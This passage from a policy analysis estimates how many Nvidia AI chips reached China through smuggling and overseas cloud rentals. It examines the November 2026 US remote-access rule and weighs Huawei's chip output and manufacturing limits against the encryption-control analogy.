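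The estimate depends most on the detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, and investigators and journalists have found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Very large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, because they involve more people and leave warehouses full of equipment. If so, investigators may have found a large share of the chips even if they have found few of the smugglers, in which case Epoch AI's estimate would be too high.

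This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's multiplication to estimate the number of chips on sale in China, and extended it to 2025. It widened the range for the number of sellers that year to between 20 and 200, since fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* had reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through a single firm. Epoch AI then assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through dealers journalists could find, and scaled up the result to cover the rest. The median estimate was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

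Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the allegations, and got a median of 660,000 with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A few extremely high results in both sets made the combined median higher than a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000. Averaging also narrowed the interval, because a high draw from one set is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing would be reasonable if the two methods were independent measurements, but five of the cases appear in both lists, and both methods depend on the same few newsrooms. The lower limit of 290,000 is less certain than it looks, because each method alone allowed for a lower figure.

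The report lists alleged smuggling of 282,000 H100-equivalents, which it rounds to nearly 300,000. It is also slightly inconsistent about this number, describing it as neither a ceiling nor a floor on actual smuggling but then calling it "almost certain" that the true total is higher. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000. If Nvidia has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the documented allegations fall to about 171,000.

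The two estimates are closer than their headline figures suggest, because one counts chips in a single year and the other processing power over a longer period that included newer, faster chips. Epoch AI compares them on the same terms, along with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the ChinaTalk newsletter. The brackets give 90 per cent intervals.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
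| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among these three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right. Zakaria projected Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch AI reused their model of the Chinese market, so a mistake about sales per seller would affect all three.

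Even so, smuggling is hard to dismiss as trivial. The Super Micro indictment, the customs gap and the open market in China are different kinds of evidence, and each points to at least tens of thousands of chips. An estimate of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents through 2025 seems reasonable. A figure above a million would be correct only if most of the trade had escaped notice while several large news organisations were looking for it.

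### What BIS has to enforce the rules with

BIS had about $55 million in 2024 to enforce all US export controls, including those on Russia, out of a total budget of $191 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three of the deals reported in the press that year. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also restrict what its investigators can do inside China. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

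With so few people, BIS relies on exporters to check their own customers. Exporters have a weak legal incentive to check carefully, because a company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. The penalties can be large. In 2023 BIS fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, more than BIS's annual budget, for sales to Huawei.

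Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is by measuring how long its signals take to reach servers in known places. This would help enforcement and replace much of the guesswork in estimates like theirs, since Nvidia could count the chips that had stopped reporting. A large estimate suited their argument because they were writing to persuade Congress to strengthen enforcement, but it is just as useful to critics who think the controls are futile. Nvidia is the company with the clearest interest in a small estimate.

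Low spending on enforcement complicates the comparison with encryption. Smuggling on this scale shows that chips get past the controls when one officer covers Southeast Asia, but it is weaker evidence of how many would get past if Washington spent more. In 1999, foreign programmers already knew how to write encryption, and a larger enforcement budget could not have changed that.

### What smuggling costs the buyer

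Researchers disagree about the price of smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 or 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal on its list, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. At a markup of 50 to 100 per cent, a fixed budget buys half to two-thirds as many chips. But Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. They also cite a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in America. Rents depend on wages, electricity and local demand as well as the supply of chips, but the report still casts some doubt on the view that the controls had made the chips scarce by then.

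Smuggled hardware is also harder to maintain. A server maker that gets a repair request from Shanghai for a machine it sold to a customer in Malaysia will want to know how the machine got there. Grunewald and Fist list a lack of maintenance requests among the signs that a cloud company has sent its chips elsewhere, which implies that the eventual users do without the maker's help. Faults are routine in a cluster of thousands of chips, so losing that help probably matters more to a large AI developer than to a university laboratory with one server.

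Large orders attract attention. One broker's sale of 2,400 H100s triggered an inspection by Nvidia. Buyers can build a large cluster from many small purchases instead, but then they have to combine equipment from different sellers and wait for all of it to arrive. The Super Micro allegations suggest that one group got around these obstacles for at least a year by ordering openly through a company that looked legitimate.

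Seizures have cost smugglers little so far. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under US pressure. Besides the 72 servers worth RM52.9 million that it seized in June 2026, it stopped a $12.2 million shipment that October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together the two were worth roughly $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the customs records for the previous two years. If officials seized a tenth of all shipments, the cost of each chip that got through would rise by about 11 per cent. They would have to seize half to double it. The risk of prison, or of losing access to all American technology, may deter smugglers more than the loss of a shipment does.

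Smuggling takes money and work for every chip, whereas somebody had to take PGP abroad only once. At the prices in the Super Micro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion before any markup, and somebody had to order, disguise, transport and install each server.

A model trained on smuggled chips can still spread as freely as PGP if its developer publishes it. Chinese financing documents appear to show that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Grunewald reports that Moonshot disputes the documents.

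## Market evidence on chips rented through overseas data centres

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips overseas that US rules forbade it to buy, and train a model on them without breaking US law. An operator in a third country, often Malaysia, bought the chips lawfully and installed them in its own data centre. Engineers in China uploaded their code and training data, ran the job remotely and downloaded the finished weights, so the chips never entered China.

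Export rules cover goods, software and technical knowledge, and BIS had long held that computing power is none of these. It advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The October 2023 chip rule required companies headquartered in China to get a licence to acquire the chips anywhere in the world, but renting a chip doesn't count as acquiring it.

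Chinese companies could rent better chips than they could lawfully buy. In 2026 they could apply to buy Nvidia's H200s, reportedly up to 75,000 per customer, but not its newer Blackwell chips, which they could rent through the cloud without a cap. The Chinese internet company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years. The Carnegie Endowment also counts at least eleven Chinese entities with ties to the state that sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds, though they may not all have obtained it.

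None of this was secret. In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes the Malaysian data centres as part of "a system the US government chose". That is broadly right, since BIS could have changed its reading of the rules at any time after October 2022.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers presumably know who pays them, but they don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure counts all AI chips sold except those that Chinese companies couldn't have rented.

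| Step | H100-equivalents left | How firm the step is |
|---|---|---|
| Count Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million | Fairly firm; Epoch AI estimated it from revenue and company disclosures |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips | 16 million | Fairly firm for the largest buyers |
| Subtract chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million | Weaker; it depends on matching developers to data centres |
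| Subtract the part of Nvidia's remaining sales that is not for rent | 9 million | Weakest; it covers many smaller buyers |

Even the firmer steps have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval spans 1.4 million, twice King's low estimate of all the chips Chinese companies rent. The third step also mixes dates. Its sales figures stop at the end of 2025, but it includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, on the assumption that their chips had needed three to six months of testing.

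But the larger problem is that 9 million is the size of the whole rental market, so Chinese companies could rent that much only if nobody else rented anything. King doesn't suggest that they rent that much, and presents the width of the range as the main finding.

The low figure is more useful. King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported, and thinks the true amount is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. The total could be lower because some reports may describe capacity that customers have reserved but can't use yet. King writes of Malaysian capacity that China "is renting, or will be renting". Unreported deals would raise the total. King also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about 1 million, which would increase China's available computing power by at least 80 per cent.

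Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, suggests checking such figures by estimating how much computing power Chinese models need and inferring from this how much their developers rent. Corvino admits that estimates of demand involve a lot of guesswork. The rental estimate would be even less certain, because it would come from subtracting one rough total from another.

Renting 670,000 chips would have given Chinese companies about as much computing power as smuggling did, by Epoch AI's median estimate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, thinks smuggling was larger. Its article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be nearly 1.2 million chips if they all drew as much power as H100s in Nvidia's standard server. On either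 estimate of smuggling, a large part of China's access to the best American chips was legal, and better enforcement of the old rules would not have reduced it.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which an agency can enforce at once while it collects comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

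BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power (more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule controls the chips and does not declare that renting out computing power is an export. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who will use the computing power.

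BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the rule lets the US government stop these rentals but doesn't require it to.

Several provisions deal with obvious ways round the licence requirement:

- An operator that buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold needs a licence for the change, even if it took no part in the original export.
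- The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- A foreign server maker can't escape by arguing that American chips are only a small part of its product, because the usual exemption for small American content doesn't apply.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Shipments in transit on 19 November get a separate grace period of about a month. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt from the data-centre requirement because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat to national security.

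A separate requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies whose ultimate parent is American don't need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports. They still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Microsoft could therefore bring chips into Malaysia for its own use without a licence, but would need one to rent 5,000 of them to ByteDance.

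The rule also affects factories that make chips to other companies' designs. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory or the company that packages them can show otherwise. It now accepts fewer ways of showing this when the designer, or its parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This will make it harder for a Chinese company to have its AI chips made abroad under another description. The repeal of the AI diffusion rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of AI models.

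### What the threshold means in chips

The diffusion rule provides a convenient conversion. It would have capped some countries at 790,000,000 TPP over three years, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates to roughly 50,000 H100s. That gives:

TPP of one H100 = 790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800

H100s at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At eight chips per server, 760 H100s fill 95 Nvidia servers, which together draw just under one megawatt. A B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so only about 333 of them reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold.

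A customer can still do useful work below the limit. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the training threshold above which the European Union's AI law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". That is far too slow for a company competing at the frontier, but the same chips could train small models, adapt existing ones or serve a modest number of users.

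The threshold is also strict compared with the diffusion rule, which critics attacked as too broad. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, that rule would have let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year under an exemption for small orders. That is about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is rough, because the exemption covered purchases by ordinary buyers, while the new threshold covers computing power supplied to Chinese companies.

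### Who the customer is

To apply the rule, a data centre has to know who uses its chips. BIS expects operators and exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership from the embargoed countries. Operators can easily recognise a contract with Tencent, but it is harder to tell who is using the chips when a newly formed Singapore company rents 2,000 of them and sublets them. A company can also change its nationality on paper quickly, as the ownership changes at Megaspeed show. BIS has so few officers in the region that it will mostly have to rely on what the operators report.

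The exemption for recommender systems adds another difficulty, because the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. A data centre operator would have to check what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is, and many customers would refuse to allow that.

Customers might also divide their work among unconnected sites, with fewer than 760 H100s at each. This would be a poor way to train a large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users' requests. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running models overseas, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's findings by the news site AIAIAI.FYI. BIS's introduction to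 the rule is also unclear about whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, because it refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies".

The new control seems to leave a larger gap inside the United States. BIS describes it as a control on exports to overseas data centres, and a sale of chips between American companies within the United States is not an export. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Johor may therefore still be able to rent them in Virginia, though American officials can easily inspect data centres in the United States. The House has passed a bill proposed by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access itself, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

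Operators with chips already installed face a fairly mild penalty if they keep serving Chinese customers without a licence after 17 February. The rule explicitly threatens their future supplies, so an operator that never intends to buy another American chip has little to lose. Most do intend to buy more, because renters want the latest generation. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, which Malaysia has good reason to take seriously.

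### The first weeks and the industry's objections

The market reacted before the 90 days were up. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by 4 December SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that suppliers and investors are "putting the brakes on anything related to China".

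At the price Tencent paid, $12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 B200s, or some 360,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of King's low estimate, but some of the affected business surely wasn't for Chinese customers, because the licence requirement for the five countries also delays projects unrelated to China. BIS can also end a delay by granting a licence. The figure is therefore better evidence that suppliers and banks take the rule seriously than that Chinese developers have lost computing power.

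In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the diffusion rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that it created a "worldwide licensing regime" for mainstream products, regardless of the size of the cluster they were meant for (SIA 2025). The new rule partly meets this complaint by naming five countries and setting a minimum size for the data-centre control. But that control applies to data centres in every foreign country, so an operator in Germany with one large Chinese customer now needs a licence to expand.

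Morrison Foerster expect disputes over the threshold and how BIS will add up linked sites, and advise companies to comment before 19 January 2027. They also call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Operators that relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 would have a strong grievance if BIS now treated their old contracts as violations. Patel and colleagues, who favour some restrictions, warn that badly designed ones damage American interests.

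The strongest version of that warning is about dependence. A Chinese developer that rents American chips indirectly pays an American supplier, writes software for American hardware, and has less reason to help Huawei improve its own. It also needs continued access, which gives Washington leverage. Once Washington uses that leverage, the developer has a strong reason not to depend on American chips again. Supporters of the rule can reply that leverage is worth little if nobody uses it, and that Chinese developers were training their best models on these chips in the meantime.

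### Renting and the encryption analogy

The trade in rented chips had no close counterpart under the encryption controls. Rented chips, like hosted models, stay under the supplier's control. If the operator closes the account, the work stops and the customer has no hardware to continue with. Renting is therefore the easiest of the main channels for Washington to close. It is easier to close than smuggling because the operator is a lawful business with an address, a bank and a need for more chips.

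However, cutting off a customer's access to the data centre doesn't recover the models it has already trained there. A model trained in Malaysia in October 2026 is a file in China by now. The chips are still in Malaysia, and an operator that has lost its largest customer may be more willing to sell them to someone who will move them to China.

The chip controls were supposed to limit China's computing power, but for years they left a large supply of it legally available to rent, and critics can fairly count that as a failure. The supply stayed open because BIS kept to a 2009 reading of the law, while cloud companies, chipmakers and several friendly governments profited. The encryption analogy predicts failure through foreign substitutes or technical impossibility, and neither played a part here. The commercial pressure is a closer parallel with the 1990s, and the case-by-case review of licences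 gives exporters an obvious opportunity to argue again that foreign customers will go elsewhere.

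## Production data on Chinese-made AI chips

A Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia can buy Huawei's at home. Critics of the controls consider this the worst outcome because the money then funds a competitor. Lewis describes the same effect with encryption, and adds in the CEPA essay that foreign makers advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning outside American export rules. The controls could backfire in this way and still do real damage. An essay in Tech Policy Press grants that they have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept worse chips, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success" if China ends up with an industry that can sustain itself.

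### Market shares

Critics use figures from the market research firm IDC. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 1.65 million of about 4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports a further shift towards Chinese suppliers in IDC's figures for the first half of 2026.

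| Supplier | Chips sold in China, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Chips sold in China, first half of 2026 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 256,000 | 6% | – | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | – | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | – | 4% |

Critics usually compare these shares with the 95 per cent that Jensen Huang claims Nvidia held before the controls, a figure he repeated to the Associated Press in 2026 (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's earlier share at 90 per cent, which still implies a steep fall.

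A company's market share rises when a competitor leaves, even if the company makes no more chips than before. Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Huawei's sales grew over the same period, but by at most 270,000 chips, about half of Nvidia's decline.

IDC also counts all chips equally, regardless of performance. This can mislead in either direction, because US rules kept Nvidia from selling China its best products. If all of Nvidia's 2.2 million chips in 2025 had been H20s, they would have equalled about 330,000 H100s. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, performs about three-quarters as many 16-bit operations as an H100, so in that case Huawei could have supplied more raw computing power than Nvidia did. That would resemble the 1990s, when Brokat's strong encryption competed with 40-bit American browsers. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%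 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC didn't say which products made up Nvidia's share in 2026 or whether they included its newest chips, so nobody can check this comparison.

China's share of the world market is much smaller. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China supplied 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026 and accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of world demand. Even if Chinese firms had sold all their chips at home, they would have met only 20 to 30 per cent of Chinese demand. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese companies held more than half of their home market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

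### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's published plans, which run to 2031, gives the most detailed estimate of what the company can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6 per cent.

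The study groups Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses. The last column of the table here shows the number of chips multiplied by their speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.76 for the 910C and 0.51 for the newer Ascend 950. The total, about 870,000 H100 equivalents, is close to Epoch AI's own.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
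| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. The estimate of smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors and calls it speculative.

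With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This baseline is pessimistic because it excludes the 950PR, which is expected to make up half of Huawei's chip output in 2026. If the 950PR is included, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents without foreign memory, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. However, the 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so it is better suited to processing prompts than to generating replies.

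Huawei does better when output is measured by total memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, reaching 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it that year, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing output.

Chinese-made AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects them to stay that far behind through 2030. Huawei's 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should roughly match a chip Nvidia introduced in late 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and argues that Washington should therefore keep the controls.

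### Why Huawei can't simply make more

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker and Huawei's main manufacturer, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It uses an older generation of machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese substitutes for the extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

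SMIC also loses more of what it prints. A factory prints many processors on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into separate pieces, called dies. Yield is the fraction of dies that work. If defects fall at random, then:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, assuming a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would yield 12 per cent. The two dies in the 910C, at about 665 square millimetres each, would yield 18 per cent, and those in the 950, at about 400, would yield 35 per cent. The higher yield is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, even though this left less silicon in each chip. SMIC's actual yields are uncertain, but Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

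A working processor then needs HBM, and stacking the memory dies is hard even for a company that already makes good conventional memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which that number rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

More memory won't close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI splits the difference in output into two factors:

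output gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, the overall gap is the 73-fold gap in chip numbers times the 2.7-fold gap in performance per chip, or nearly 200-fold. For 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100-fold. CXMT's expansion would close most of the gap in chip numbers, but the gap in performance per chip would more than triple. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would limit its total computing power almost as much as the memory shortage would.

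Finally, developers need software that uses the chips efficiently. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers call it unstable and badly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers move their code to CANN. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, developers trained more than 90 per cent on Western hardware.

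Huawei's best way to make up for its weaker chips is to connect more of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips, and it planned to ship another with up to 8,192 in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. This approach can work for some tasks, but data slows down as it crosses a network that large, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how much.

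The backfire claim is also most convincing here. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips hard and exposed their faults. The controls keep Nvidia's chips from Chinese developers, which gives those developers a reason to do the same with Huawei's chips. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it says the process is only beginning.

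### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

IDC counts Huawei's chips as Chinese, but when investigators took apart a 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean. Huawei couldn't legally order the dies and appears to have got them through Chinese intermediaries, chiefly Sophgo, which bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million dies to Huawei's shell companies. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it followed the rules.

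Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, which have one die each, and 610,000 of its 910C chips, which have two. Those chips would have needed about 1.5 million working dies, so TSMC's two million dies could have supplied nearly all of them. SMIC made some of the dies, but nobody outside the companies knows what share.

Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the new limits took effect. Each stack held 16 gigabytes and a 910C uses 128, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei's growth in 2025 is therefore better evidence that Washington closed the gaps late than that China had become self-sufficient. Rhodium Group gives the delay as one reason it would be premature to declare the controls a failure.

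### Production in the second half of 2026

No one has published a count of Chinese AI chips made since June. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62 per cent more than IDC counted in the first half. *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei itself expects to reach that number.

Zhang cites a higher forecast from the research firm TrendForce, which expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to rise 83 per cent to five million in 2026. That implies about 2.7 million in 2025, which matches neither IDC's 1.65 million Chinese chips nor its total of 4 million, so the two firms must be counting different things. IDC's definition also seems to differ from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI counts 4.5 million Nvidia AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. By IDC's figures, almost half of those would have gone to China, which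 is hard to believe because Washington blocked the H20 for months that year. IDC probably includes cheaper cards.

Company accounts are a weaker guide to AI chip production than they seem. SMIC's revenue rose 6 per cent between the second and third quarters, to a record $3.19 billion, but SMIC makes many kinds of chip. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, which the company attributed to higher production and to higher prices during a memory shortage. The shortage also gives CXMT a good reason to keep making ordinary memory instead of HBM.

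On 25 November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high, unless the unnamed supplier is Chinese and further along in production than outsiders realise.

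Huawei has moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). If it is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei says, it will roughly match Nvidia's H100 more than four years after that chip's release. The earlier launch improves on the plan that Epoch AI studied, but it doesn't increase memory production.

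### Whether the controls caused the growth

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. The government has put an estimated $150 billion into the programme it began in 2014, and aimed to meet 70 per cent of its chip demand from domestic production by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. China's 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness. ITIF argues that the controls sped up China's efforts, but notes that Huawei already had an Ascend chip, made by TSMC, in 2019.

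Huawei's break with TSMC is the clearest example of the restrictions' effect. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in 2023 the company released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Brookings presents this as Huawei's response to the embargo, and that seems right. Huawei evidently still preferred TSMC, since it went to great trouble to get TSMC's dies. Without the restrictions, SMIC would probably never have won Huawei, its most important customer.

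Without the restrictions, Huawei would probably have had better chips, because it could have ordered them openly from TSMC, on the same processes that Nvidia uses, with Korean memory. Critics who treat SMIC's rise as a rival to TSMC as proof that the restrictions backfired are overlooking that the restrictions also made Huawei a weaker rival to Nvidia.

To measure how much of the growth since 2022 comes from the controls, researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without them. They could compare Chinese progress in controlled products with progress in similar uncontrolled ones, but the controls cover a narrow set of unusual products, so close comparisons are scarce. They could also look for changes in investment after each new rule that earlier plans don't explain, or use reversals in US policy. If Chinese orders for Huawei chips had jumped when the US blocked the H20 in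 April 2025 and dropped when sales resumed, that would have been good evidence for the backfire claim. The Chinese government spoiled this test by discouraging companies from buying the H20 once it was available again.

Solar panels and electric cars offer a rough comparison. China became a leading producer of both without any comparable American embargo, and Tesla built cars there and trained workers whom Chinese competitors later hired. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses these cases to warn against judging controls by anecdote, but doesn't claim that controls would have stopped either industry. The cases do show that selling freely to China doesn't prevent Chinese rivals from emerging.

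### Lewis's case for selling chips and withholding tools

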